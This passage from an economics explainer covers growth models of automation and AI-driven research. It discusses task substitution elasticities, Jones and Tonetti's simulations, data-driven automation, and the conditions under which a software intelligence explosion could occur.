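where w/r is the wage divided by the cost of using a machine. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.5 and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to that cost. If b is fixed, firms raise capital per worker by about 5 per cent. If the higher wage also leads them to automate one more task in a hundred, taking b from 50 to 51 per cent, capital per worker rises by about 9 per cent. An economist who could not observe b would report an elasticity of 0.92.

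This is why Jones and Tonetti treat estimates for capital and labour as upper bounds. It also means that even the uncorrected average of 0.9 is compatible with tasks being strong complements. In their model, where tasks are strong complements, automation accelerates growth remarkably slowly.

Substitution between tasks may become easier over time, because firms that have decades to adjust can redesign products and processes to need less of whatever is scarce. Trammell and Korinek cite this pattern for energy, whose elasticity of substitution with other inputs is often far below one in the short run but significantly higher over longer periods. Research may also have a different σ from the rest of the economy, and the few attempts to measure it concern how well computing power replaces researchers in AI.

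### How long an explosion could last with σ below one

When σ is below one, capital's shares in goods production and research replace the fixed exponents α and ξ. These shares fall as capital accumulates, so γ can start above one and then drop below it. The article in World Commerce Review calls this "endogenous dampening": as AI workers become more numerous, output responds less to adding more, and the growth they cause trails off.

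How soon this happens depends strongly on σ. Suppose machines do the same share of tasks in both sectors, idea difficulty is 3, and κ and λ are one. The economy starts with just enough capital for machines to do every task they can, so capital's share starts at b. γ falls to one when capital's share drops to 75 per cent. The table shows how many times larger capital per worker has become by then.

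| σ | Machines do 90% of tasks | Machines do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 3,500 |
| 0.9 | 20,000 | 46 trillion |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

With 90 per cent automation and σ at 0.5, the feedback loop weakens below the threshold once capital per worker has tripled. If capital initially grows by 5 per cent a year, its growth rate would reach no more than about 6 per cent before then. With σ at 0.3, the acceleration would be even smaller. Whether growth explodes would then depend on the remaining tenth of tasks, as in the models with a fixed ceiling.

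With σ at 0.9, the tasks still done by people would prevent infinite output, but only after capital per worker had grown twenty-thousandfold, and growth could accelerate a great deal before that. A σ of 0.7 lies between these cases. Acceleration would stop fairly soon if people still did a tenth of tasks, but a very long boom would be possible if they did only a hundredth.

With the corrected estimate of 0.3, the last tasks are therefore decisive, and more so if tasks are harder to substitute for one another than capital is for labour. γ can then stay above one only if machines keep taking over new tasks quickly enough to stop capital's share from falling.

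## When technological progress sets the pace of automation

The models so far take the pace of automation as given. Aghion, Jones and Jones fix θ, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, or choose a path for it. But machines can do more tasks mainly because technology improves, and if automation speeds up research, technology improves faster. In a model with this feedback loop, growth can explode even though people still do some tasks at every finite level of technology.

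### A human share that depends on technology

Suppose that the human share of tasks shrinks as ideas accumulate:

1 − b = A^(−μ)

When the stock of ideas, A, grows by 1 per cent, the human share of tasks falls by μ per cent. If μ is 2, a tenfold increase in A leaves people with a hundredth of the tasks they had. Some human tasks remain for any finite A.

Suppose also that machines are plentiful, so that research input is at its ceiling of S·(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)), where S is the number of researchers and σ is below one. Putting A^(−μ) in place of 1 − b gives

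R = S · A^(μ/(1 − σ))

The ceiling now rises with the stock of ideas. Substitute it into the idea production function and divide by A:

growth rate of A = S^λ · A^(λμ/(1 − σ) − (1 − φ))

This is the one-variable equation for a singularity, with ε equal to the exponent on A. With a fixed number of researchers, growth explodes if

λμ/(1 − σ) > 1 − φ

The left side measures how much a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas speeds up research by automating more of it, and the right side is idea difficulty. With the economy-wide idea difficulty of 3 and λ equal to one, μ must exceed 1.5 if σ is 0.5, or 2.1 if σ is 0.3.

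When the condition holds, A reaches infinity at a finite date, and A^(−μ) reaches zero on the same date. The economy therefore reaches complete automation and infinite output at the same time, and people have tasks at every moment before then. Output explodes because the pace of automation, θ, keeps rising, as it equals μ times the growth rate of ideas.

The next table uses μ = 2, σ = 0.5, λ = 1 and an idea difficulty of 3, which makes ε = 1. Ideas initially grow by 2 per cent a year, and people initially perform half of all tasks. The last column shows the human share if θ stays at its initial 4 per cent.

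| Year | Growth of ideas | θ | Human share | Human share on a fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 4% | 8% | 12.5% | 18% |
| 40 | 10% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 45 | 20% | 40% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 49 | 100% | 200% | 0.02% | 7% |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 7% |

When automation follows the fixed timetable, research input grows by 8 per cent a year and the growth of ideas settles at 2.7 per cent a year. After 25 years, the share of tasks automated differs between the two economies by only about six percentage points.

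If μ is 1 instead of 2, the condition fails. The stock of ideas then grows by the same amount each year, and the human share takes 450 years to fall from 50 to 5 per cent. The share still approaches zero, but ever more slowly. But if the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate of ideas and θ both settle at 1 per cent. This model can therefore also produce the steady timetable that Aghion and his co-authors assumed, when the feedback from ideas to automation is too weak to cause an explosion.

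Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same inequality for research on AI itself and proves that A cannot reach infinity in finite time unless it holds. Because that model has a fixed stock of computing power, software must also become more efficient quickly enough. Tadepalli notes that earlier work on AI research began by assuming full automation. A condition on the speed of automation is easier to check because the speed can be observed before automation is complete. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a growth model based on a network of innovations, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

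The assumption that machines are plentiful is strong. In the earlier example, capital can grow by at most 15 per cent a year if machines never improve, but the ceiling on research in the table rises faster than that from about year 23. Capital would then limit research and prevent the singularity. This kind of explosion therefore requires that new ideas make machines more productive as well as more versatile.

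### Automation that firms choose

New ideas do both in Jones and Tonetti's model, where the pace of automation follows from firms' decisions about costs. People and machines can both do a task, but with different productivity. When the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, machines become m per cent better at every task and people become p per cent better. Machines' productivity relative to people's also differs between tasks. If tasks are lined up from 0 to 1, starting with those that suit machines best, the relative productivity of machines near the end of the line is proportional to

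(1 − i)^ν

where i is the task's position. A high ν means that the last tasks are much harder for machines than those just before them. (Jones and Tonetti write θ with subscripts for m and p, and μ for ν.)

A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Automation therefore advances as machines improve faster than people and as wages rise relative to the cost of a machine. Research uses goods instead of researchers, and these goods, R, are a constant share of total output. Automating tasks in goods production therefore automates research too. More ideas lead to more automation and output, and the extra output funds more research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel.

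The long-run outcome depends on how good machines are at the last task. If they can do it at all, even badly, rising wages eventually make them cheaper than people at every task, and automation is complete at a finite date. If machines are useless at a group of tasks, people keep those tasks for ever. If machines are useless only at the last task, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it while A is finite.

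The intermediate case is the most informative, because capital's share of income, c, settles at a constant:

c = 1/(ν·(1 − σ))

The race between automation and cheaper machines ends in a tie here. With income shares constant, output per person grows as fast as the ceiling that human tasks impose:

growth of output per person = p·g_A + θ/(1 − σ)

g_A is the growth rate of ideas. The pace of automation is

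θ = [(m − p)·g_A + growth of output per person]/ν

The first term in the bracket is the rate at which machines improve relative to people. The second is there because capital per worker grows in line with output per worker and raises wages relative to the cost of a machine. Substituting this θ into the previous equation and using the formula for c gives

growth of output per person = (p + m·c/(1 − c)) · g_A

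It remains to find how much ideas grow when output does. Since research spending is a constant share of output, 1 per cent more output eventually brings λ/(1 − φ) per cent more ideas. Multiplying the two effects gives the index that Jones and Tonetti call Φ:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) · (p + m·c/(1 − c))

Φ is the percentage by which output eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 per cent. The first factor covers the step from research to ideas. In the bracket, p is the benefit from people improving at their tasks. The improvement in machines, m, is weighted by the capital share c because that is the share of costs that goes to automated tasks. Dividing by 1 − c adds the multiplier from Zeira's model.

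If Φ is below one, output per person grows at a long-run rate of n·Φ/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate. If Φ is above one, growth explodes even with a constant population. The elasticity σ affects Φ only through c. For a given ν, a lower σ reduces capital's long-run share of income, which weakens the feedback.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, machines continue to improve relative to people at the average rate seen across American private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people at the rate seen in the computer industry. Both simulations set σ to 0.3, λ to 1, idea difficulty to 3, p to 0.5 and population growth to 1 per cent a year.

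| | Like past private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in improvement over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Improvement in machines per 1% more ideas (m) | 4.13% | 9.96% |
| Initial θ | 1.7% | 4% |
| Fall in the human share per 1% more ideas (μ) | 1.65% | 4.0% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |

The fourth row follows from the paper's equations and allows a comparison with the simpler model above, where μ had to exceed 2.1 at this σ. Because people also improve in this model, the threshold falls to 1.75. The first version falls just short of it, and the second far exceeds it.

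The March 2026 draft appears to swap two values in its list of parameters. It lists ν as 3.46, but with that value capital's share would settle at 41 per cent and Φ would be 1.13 in the first version, so growth would explode there too. With ν at 3.93, the next value in the list, the formulas reproduce the reported capital share of about 36 per cent and both reported values of Φ.

The next table shows what happens in each of the three cases.

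| Machines' ability at the last tasks | Like past private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| None, at a group of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |
| None, at the single last task | Growth slowly approaches 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Some, at every task | Growth explodes after more than 75 years | Infinite income before 2060 |

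Jones and Tonetti relate the low rate in the first row to the initial rate at which people improve, 0.5 per cent a year. But people improve half as fast as ideas grow, and the growth of ideas would slow to about 0.4 per cent a year, so the formula for long-run growth gives only about 0.2 per cent.

In the first version, growth is still only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2 per cent. The three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, because the tasks that machines can never do start to hold growth back only when few other human tasks are left. Even with perfect data on growth up to the 2090s, we could not tell whether automation would ever be complete. The 19 per cent is also far off, because the economy approaches it very slowly when Φ is so close to one.

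In the second version, growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year in 2020, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. American incomes did not grow at 4.2 per cent a year in the early 2020s, so the dates are more useful as intervals, with income becoming infinite within 40 years of machines starting to improve this fast. Jones and Tonetti write that the explosion occurs only when the last weak links are automated. In the case with a vanishing human share, however, the last weak links are automated only at the moment of the explosion.

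They find it surprising that an explosion with a Φ of 2 takes so long, since a one-variable approximation gives only 23 years. That approximation applies Φ to output. If it is written in terms of ideas instead, ε is (1 − φ)·(Φ − 1), or about 3.2, and ideas initially grow by 1 per cent a year, which gives 31 years. Some of the remaining delay probably comes from capital, which falls behind output once growth accelerates.

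### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

Both versions rely on a history of automation that no statistical office had collected. Jones and Tonetti obtained it from Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They first asked it to list at least 100 tasks that people could in principle perform and that have been essential to an industry both in 1950 and today. They then had it estimate, for every tenth year, what fraction of each task machines did, and averaged the answers with equal weights.

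For private business, the automated share b rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023, which corresponds to a θ of about 1.7 per cent a year. In January, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. The published instructions to the model also contain an error, as those for the car industry refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task. More fundamentally, b depends on how finely the model divides up the work. A list with ten kinds of clerical work and one kind of nursing would show more automation than a list with one kind of clerical work and ten kinds of nursing.

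In the economic statistics, the multiplier on labour, C, grew by 2.3 per cent a year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for θ/(1 − σ), or 2.4 points, which leaves the −0.1 given earlier for people's improvement and other productivity growth. Machines must account for the difference between that −0.1 and the 1.2 per cent annual growth in total factor productivity. Because machines received only 35 per cent of income, they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

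This calculation assumes that firms automate tasks that take at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. People evolved to walk and see but not to multiply large numbers, so the tasks that take people the most effort are often the first that machines can do. If firms had begun with tasks that took little labour, automation would explain less of the growth in C and people's own improvement more.

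The results for individual industries vary widely. The first two rows start in 1950 and the others in 1987.

| Sector | θ | Improvement of people plus other productivity growth, at most | Machines' lead over people, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | −0.1% | 3.6 points |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.2 points |
| Computers | 4.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 points |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | −0.5% | 5.5 points |
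| Retail trade | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8.5 points |
| Software | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.8 points |

The second simulation extends only one of the computer industry's two advantages to the rest of the economy: the rapid improvement of its machines relative to people. It leaves out the other, productivity growth of up to 9 per cent a year that did not depend on that improvement. In both versions, Jones and Tonetti let people improve by 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

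How much past growth came from automation depends on what counts as automation. Switching from a person to a machine adds nothing by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than the person would have. A summary of a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. That is much less than the 87 per cent of productivity growth that would have disappeared if automation had stopped in 1950.

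The robustness checks vary σ and θ. With σ at 0.1, machines' lead in private business falls to 2.2 points a year, and with σ at 0.5, it rises to 6.2. Halving θ, which nearly closes the gap in private business, makes people improve faster than machines in software. Jones and Tonetti do not report what these changes would do to the simulations, but they give an approximate formula for Φ that shows how much depends on θ:

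Φ ≈ (people's improvement + θ/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

In the first version, people improve by 0.5 per cent a year and total output grows by 3 per cent, including population growth. The table varies θ and keeps σ at 0.3.

| Past automation rate, θ | Φ | Long-run growth of output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 1.5% | 0.88 | 7% |
| 1.7% | 0.98 | 41% |
| 2% | 1.12 | Explosion |
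| 4% | 2.07 | Explosion |

The estimate of θ is 1.7 per cent, just below the borderline of 1.75 per cent. ChatGPT's answers are far too uncertain to distinguish between the two, so the model cannot establish whether a continuation of past patterns would eventually cause an explosion. The 19 per cent figure is also fragile, because the approximate formula gives 41 per cent from nearly the same inputs. The slow start is a more robust result, because growth accelerates very gradually whenever Φ is slightly above or below one.

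Part of the early acceleration comes from Jones and Tonetti's assumption that a past decline in other productivity fades. People improve by 0.5 per cent a year in the simulation and the historical total was −0.1 per cent, so other productivity must have been falling by 0.6 per cent a year. Phasing out this decline would add as much as 0.6 percentage points to growth even if automation never sped up.

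The results have changed between drafts. In January, the model was beyond the threshold for explosive growth, machines' lead was at least 5 percentage points a year, and income in 2060 was 19 per cent above trend. In March, that income gain was 13 per cent. In slides from May, Jones raises it to 15 per cent and renames the second version "Moore's Law Everywhere", with growth of 13 per cent by 2040, up from just under 10 per cent in the March draft. In July, Bayesian Investor cites a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. These revisions hardly change the next few decades of the first version, but they make the second considerably faster.

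### Critics who expect faster growth

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, arguing that the historical data describe machines that each did one thing, whereas AI systems began about a decade ago to apply what they learned at one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this change. The forecast that machines will outperform people in about 2030 depends on robots capable of general labour. Bayesian Investor reads the slower of the two simulations as putting such robots in the 2040s or later. This difference in dates probably explains almost all of the disagreement about growth.

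The argument is mainly about ν. Jones and Tonetti assume that a new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, so the tasks that machines are worst at stay equally far behind. A system that could learn any task would narrow those gaps. If ν were 3 instead of 3.93, capital's share would settle at 48 per cent and Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.4, even if machines improved no faster on average. The evidence for such a change is much better for software than for physical work. Bayesian Investor relies on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures mostly on software, and assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. Robots' software may improve in that way, but their hardware also has to become cheap and reliable, which Bayesian Investor regards as fairly ordinary engineering.

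Coey objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so a better way to train AI and a better way to make cement count as the same kind of discovery, and AI that improves AI cannot advance faster than other technology. Coey also doubts that λ and φ would stay at their historical values. AI could help scientists find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, and direct research more efficiently, which would raise λ. Even a small change would matter in the long run. If idea difficulty fell from 3 to 2.8, Φ would rise from 0.95 to 1.02.

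Such a small change would still be hard to notice for decades. The economy would reach the growth that optimists expect by 2040 only if Φ were far above one or if it started much further along the path. Coey's proposal to add digital workers takes the second route. These workers would be a separate input that companies could multiply by investing in AI, so the supply of labour for the remaining human tasks would no longer grow only with population. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them into a model.

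### Automation driven by data

In the June 2026 version of *Data-Driven Automation*, Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia model technological progress as a by-product of ordinary work rather than the result of research. Doing a task generates data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work, and the data make machines better at that task. People are more productive than machines when data are scarce, but machines keep improving long after people have stopped. Machines' productivity is proportional to D^q, where D is the accumulated data on a task and q is between zero and one, so each additional unit of data raises productivity by less than the last.

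First hold the stock of capital, K, fixed. Suppose that tasks are alike and that machines already do nearly all of them, so each automated task produces about K·D^q. People do a share 1 − b of tasks and produce L/(1 − b) of each. Firms move tasks to machines until the two quantities are equal, which gives

1 − b = L/(K·D^q)

D grows each year by the output of each task, K·D^q. It is therefore proportional to t^(1/(1 − q)), and the human share falls in proportion to t^(−q/(1 − q)). This means that data alone automate the last tasks very slowly. If q is 0.2, the human share halves each time the number of years elapsed grows sixteenfold. Machines could do these remaining tasks, but people keep them because human labor is still cheaper.

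Now let people save a share s of output. The same production that adds to data then also adds to capital. Leaving out wear and the initial stocks, K equals s·D, and so

dD/dt = s·D^(1 + q)

This is the one-variable equation with ε equal to q. Growth explodes for any positive q, however quickly the returns to data diminish. If data initially grow by 5 per cent a year, the singularity occurs after 40 years when q is 0.5 and after 100 years when q is 0.2. The human share is inversely proportional to K·D^q, so it reaches zero on the same date. The same technology therefore leads to asymptotic automation when capital is fixed and to complete automation when capital accumulates.

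Farboodi, Koh and Xia prove this result for households that choose how much to save. The explosion occurs even if machines wear out, because data do not wear out and people keep producing more of them even if machines become scarce. William Nordhaus's earlier model also ended in a singularity, but it assumed that capital and labour substitute easily for each other and that machines improve at a steady, exogenous rate. In Farboodi, Koh and Xia's model, the elasticity of substitution σ can be below one, and the improvement comes from production. Wages stagnate in the long run even as output explodes, because the data that people generate allow machines to replace them.

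Weak links have a different role here than in Jones and Tonetti's model. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks at which machines are worst. This generates data where they are scarcest, and automation spreads to every task in the long run. If σ is above 1/q and tasks differ enough in how well machines use data, capital can instead concentrate on the tasks that machines already do well, and with a fixed capital stock automation is never complete. Farboodi, Koh and Xia find that this cannot happen if data from each task eventually help machines with every other task, directly or through a chain of similar tasks. But automation can still be very uneven. If data from software work mostly help machines with software, machines become so valuable there that the rest of the economy may adopt them later.

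The singularity depends on machines' productivity rising without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi, Koh and Xia base this rise on scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data. They also assume that productivity at a task is inversely related to the error, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. If a robot with a thousand times as much data about changing bandages made fewer mistakes but worked no faster, productivity would level off. Growth would then be exponential, as in the AK model with a constant A.

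The proof also assumes a fixed set of tasks. Farboodi, Koh and Xia suggest that people could keep a temporary advantage at new tasks, for which no data exist yet. If new tasks appear quickly, people are needed to perform them and generate the first data. If new tasks appear slowly, or closely resemble older ones, machines may be able to take them over almost as soon as they exist.

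## Automating AI research

In most of these models, growth can accelerate only as fast as people build machines. AI research might escape that limit. If AI systems do the research and produce software that gets more work out of each chip, a laboratory can run more automated researchers without buying hardware. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from improving software while computing hardware and human staff stay the same.

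### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine complete automation, with AI systems that can replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. They ask whether progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They define software as everything except the hardware: network designs, training methods, data and the programs that let a model use tools.

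Let A be the useful work that AI does per unit of computing power (compute, for short). With a fixed stock of chips, the number of automated researchers is proportional to A, and so is research input. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^λ · A^φ

This is the one-variable equation with ε = λ − (1 − φ), so growth explodes if

r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1

The same condition applies to automated research in the economy-wide model, but there capital lags behind ideas and delays the explosion, whereas copies of a program have no such lag. The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once, so we can estimate it by comparing their past growth rates.

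Efficiency has grown quickly, although estimates vary. Eth and Davidson report that the compute needed to run an image-recognition system of given quality fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled every 15 months. For training language models, the doubling time was about 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that drop. They adopt a doubling time of six months for the efficiency of both training and running.

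Tadepalli estimates that the number of staff at the leading laboratories has been growing 2.4-fold a year, which means doubling about every ten months. Combined with a six-month doubling time for efficiency, this gives an r of about 1.6. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Tadepalli also collects other estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.3 for computer vision, and 1.9 for language models.

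The difference between these values matters greatly, as the next table shows. The table assumes that machines do all the research, that λ is one, and that efficiency initially doubles every six months.

| r | Efficiency gain before progress is twice as fast | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Progress slows down | – |
| 1.07 | 40,000-fold | 11 |
| 1.2 | 64-fold | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 8-fold | 2.2 |
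| 2 | 4-fold | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.5-fold | 1.0 |

The six-month figure reflects the pace of human researchers. Eth and Davidson expect a much faster start, because the available chips could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If progress began at ten times the old pace, every date in the last column would arrive in a tenth of the time. The middle column would not change, and when r is barely above one, software would still have to improve enormously before progress accelerated noticeably.

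### Two conditions when people keep some tasks

Laboratories are still automating research one task at a time, although complete automation is a convenient starting point for analysis. Tadepalli's model covers this period of partial automation and never reaches complete automation. As before, a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology reduces the human share 1 − b by μ per cent. The improvement now also raises the output of each unit of compute on automated tasks by η per cent.

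Effective compute, X, is the work that the chips can do, measured in researchers. With S human researchers, research input cannot exceed S + X, the combined supply of human and machine labour. It also cannot exceed S·(1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)), the ceiling that human tasks impose. The table gives research input for S = 1 and σ = 0.5.

| Automated share b | X = 10 | X = 1,000 | X = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
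| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 | 9,110 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1,001 | 91,100 |

When machines do half the research tasks, multiplying effective compute by 10,000 barely raises research input, because it is limited by the half that people still do. When effective compute is scarce, automating more tasks soon stops helping, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. Research input keeps rising only if effective compute and the share of automated tasks rise together.

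An explosion therefore requires both

λη/(1 − φ) > 1 (efficiency)

λμ/((1 − σ)(1 − φ)) > 1 (capability)

and the smaller of the two ratios determines how fast progress eventually accelerates. The efficiency ratio is Eth and Davidson's r. Better efficiency does for automated researchers what population growth does for human ones in a semi-endogenous model, by adding to their number. Without it, a laboratory has a fixed population of machine researchers looking for ideas that are ever harder to find, even if those machines can do almost any task. The capability ratio is the condition from the previous section. If it is below one, cheap machines pile up in front of the tasks that people still do.

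In Tadepalli's model, AI becomes more capable only when a task moves from people to machines. An AI system that writes better code at the same cost has become more efficient, because machines already wrote code. A system with better judgement than any human scientist about which experiments to run would also count as more efficient, so the model leaves out explosions driven by superhuman research taste.

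### What the estimates depend on

Tadepalli averages four estimates and finds that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Staff double every 9.7 months. Dividing the staff doubling time by the efficiency doubling time gives an efficiency ratio of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This is lower than the 1.6 above only because Tadepalli uses an efficiency doubling time of nine months instead of six.

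Half the weight in that average goes to the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. This measure is the most relevant because it concerns running a model rather than training one, but it relies on a few openly available models over a short period. Using it alone would raise the ratio to about 1.4. The other half comes from three studies of training. Two find gains of 2.5 to 2.7-fold a year, while the third, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, finds 9 per cent. Leaving out the third would raise the ratio to about 1.3. Counting laboratories' growing compute for experiments as a research input would lower the ratio to 0.8.

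Calculating the capability ratio requires the rate at which people's share of research tasks shrinks, but no public record shows which of those tasks machines do. Tadepalli infers the rate from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The inference assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, so a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that the lengths of long tasks, weighted by the hours they take, follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, as in Korinek and Suh's model.

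Tadepalli puts that fraction at 60 per cent. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Software accounts for 46 per cent of this growth and larger training runs for the rest. With hardware fixed, the horizon would therefore double every 285 days, and software would remove about 69 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At a σ of 0.61, the capability condition requires only 28 per cent a year. Converting both percentages to continuous rates and dividing the first by the second gives the ratio of 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

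This margin is less secure than it looks, because the 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates about 30 per cent of the remaining work and the ratio drops to about 1.4. It drops by a similar amount if σ is zero. With both changes, the ratio is about 0.5 and the condition fails. The tasks are also unusually tidy, with automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. If people spend many of their research hours on problems without those features, the human share is shrinking more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

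Tadepalli then draws 200,000 sets of values from ranges that cover the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% interval | Share above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold, and growth explodes, in 49 per cent of the simulations. In another 37 per cent, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not. Tadepalli says that 49 per cent should not be read as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the width and shape of each range. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the simulations. Growth explodes in none of the simulations with efficiency growth in the slowest fifth, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning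 the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

Even if the central estimates are right, the explosion would start slowly. With an efficiency ratio of 1.07, a λ of one and efficiency initially doubling every nine months, the singularity comes about 17 years after machines start doing nearly all the research. A software explosion within a year or two requires either a ratio well above one or a large jump in research input at the start.

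### Whether researchers can replace experiments

In Tadepalli's model, compute is used only to run automated researchers, whereas laboratories also use it to test ideas. Eth and Davidson recognise that the need for compute to run experiments is an obstacle, as are the months it takes to train each new model, but they argue that better algorithms would also make experiments and training runs faster.

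*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats research as a combination of thinking and experiments. In the model, AI can replace human researchers completely, so the supply of thinking grows with software efficiency, while the compute for experiments stays fixed. Whether an explosion occurs then depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments.

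| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above one | r > 1 |
| Exactly one | r × (researchers' share of research costs) > 1 |
| Below one | φ > 1 |

The last condition requires ideas to get easier to find, and so quickly that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If thinking and experiments are complements, automating all the thinking produces a surge in progress that ends when laboratories cannot run enough experiments.

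The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put compute at about two-thirds of research costs, so r has to exceed three. Their figures for the growth of software and research inputs imply an r just below one, and even the estimate for language models is only 1.9. Dividing by three to adjust for compute's share gives about a third and 0.6, both below the adjusted threshold of one. They propose experiments to settle the question, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

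Whitfill and Wu try to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If firms responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. By this measure the elasticity is 2.58, so the condition for an explosion is the easy one in the first row.

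But experiments grew larger along with the models. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, its price rose faster than wages even as chips got cheaper, yet firms still spent a growing share of their money on compute. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments this way, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

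Neither estimate deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, and firms may have bought more compute because they had discovered that larger models worked better, regardless of its price. The second estimate also relies on a single figure for research compute, from a year when OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training. Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every firm and year, which fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments by assumption and puts nearly the same quantity on both sides of the regression. They acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

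Their model makes the disagreement with Eth and Davidson more precise. Better algorithms let a laboratory run a given experiment with less compute, but they also let it train a more powerful frontier model with the same compute. If useful experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, these two effects cancel and the number of experiments the laboratory can run does not change. This obstacle goes away only if researchers learn more and more from experiments that are small relative to the frontier. Automated researchers might be good at this, but the history of human-run laboratories provides little evidence either way.

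Experiments are one of several possible bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds data, compute for training, compute for running models, and the parts of research that AI agents cannot yet do. Any of these bottlenecks reduces how much gains in AI capability improve algorithms.

### Models with a finite requirement for complete automation

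Two simulation models, the compute-centric model and GATE, drop the assumption of fixed hardware. Davidson published the compute-centric model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and the research organisation Epoch AI published GATE in 2025. The compute-centric model includes partial automation, hardware research and rising spending on compute, as well as software (Davidson and Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, 2025).

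Both models link the automated share of tasks to effective compute for training, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More demanding tasks need more effective compute, but both models assume that even the most demanding task needs a finite amount, so b reaches one at a finite date as long as effective compute keeps growing. In Tadepalli's model, automation is complete only when A is infinite, because the human share is A^(−μ). This matches Korinek and Suh's distinction between a distribution of task complexity with a maximum and one with an endless tail.

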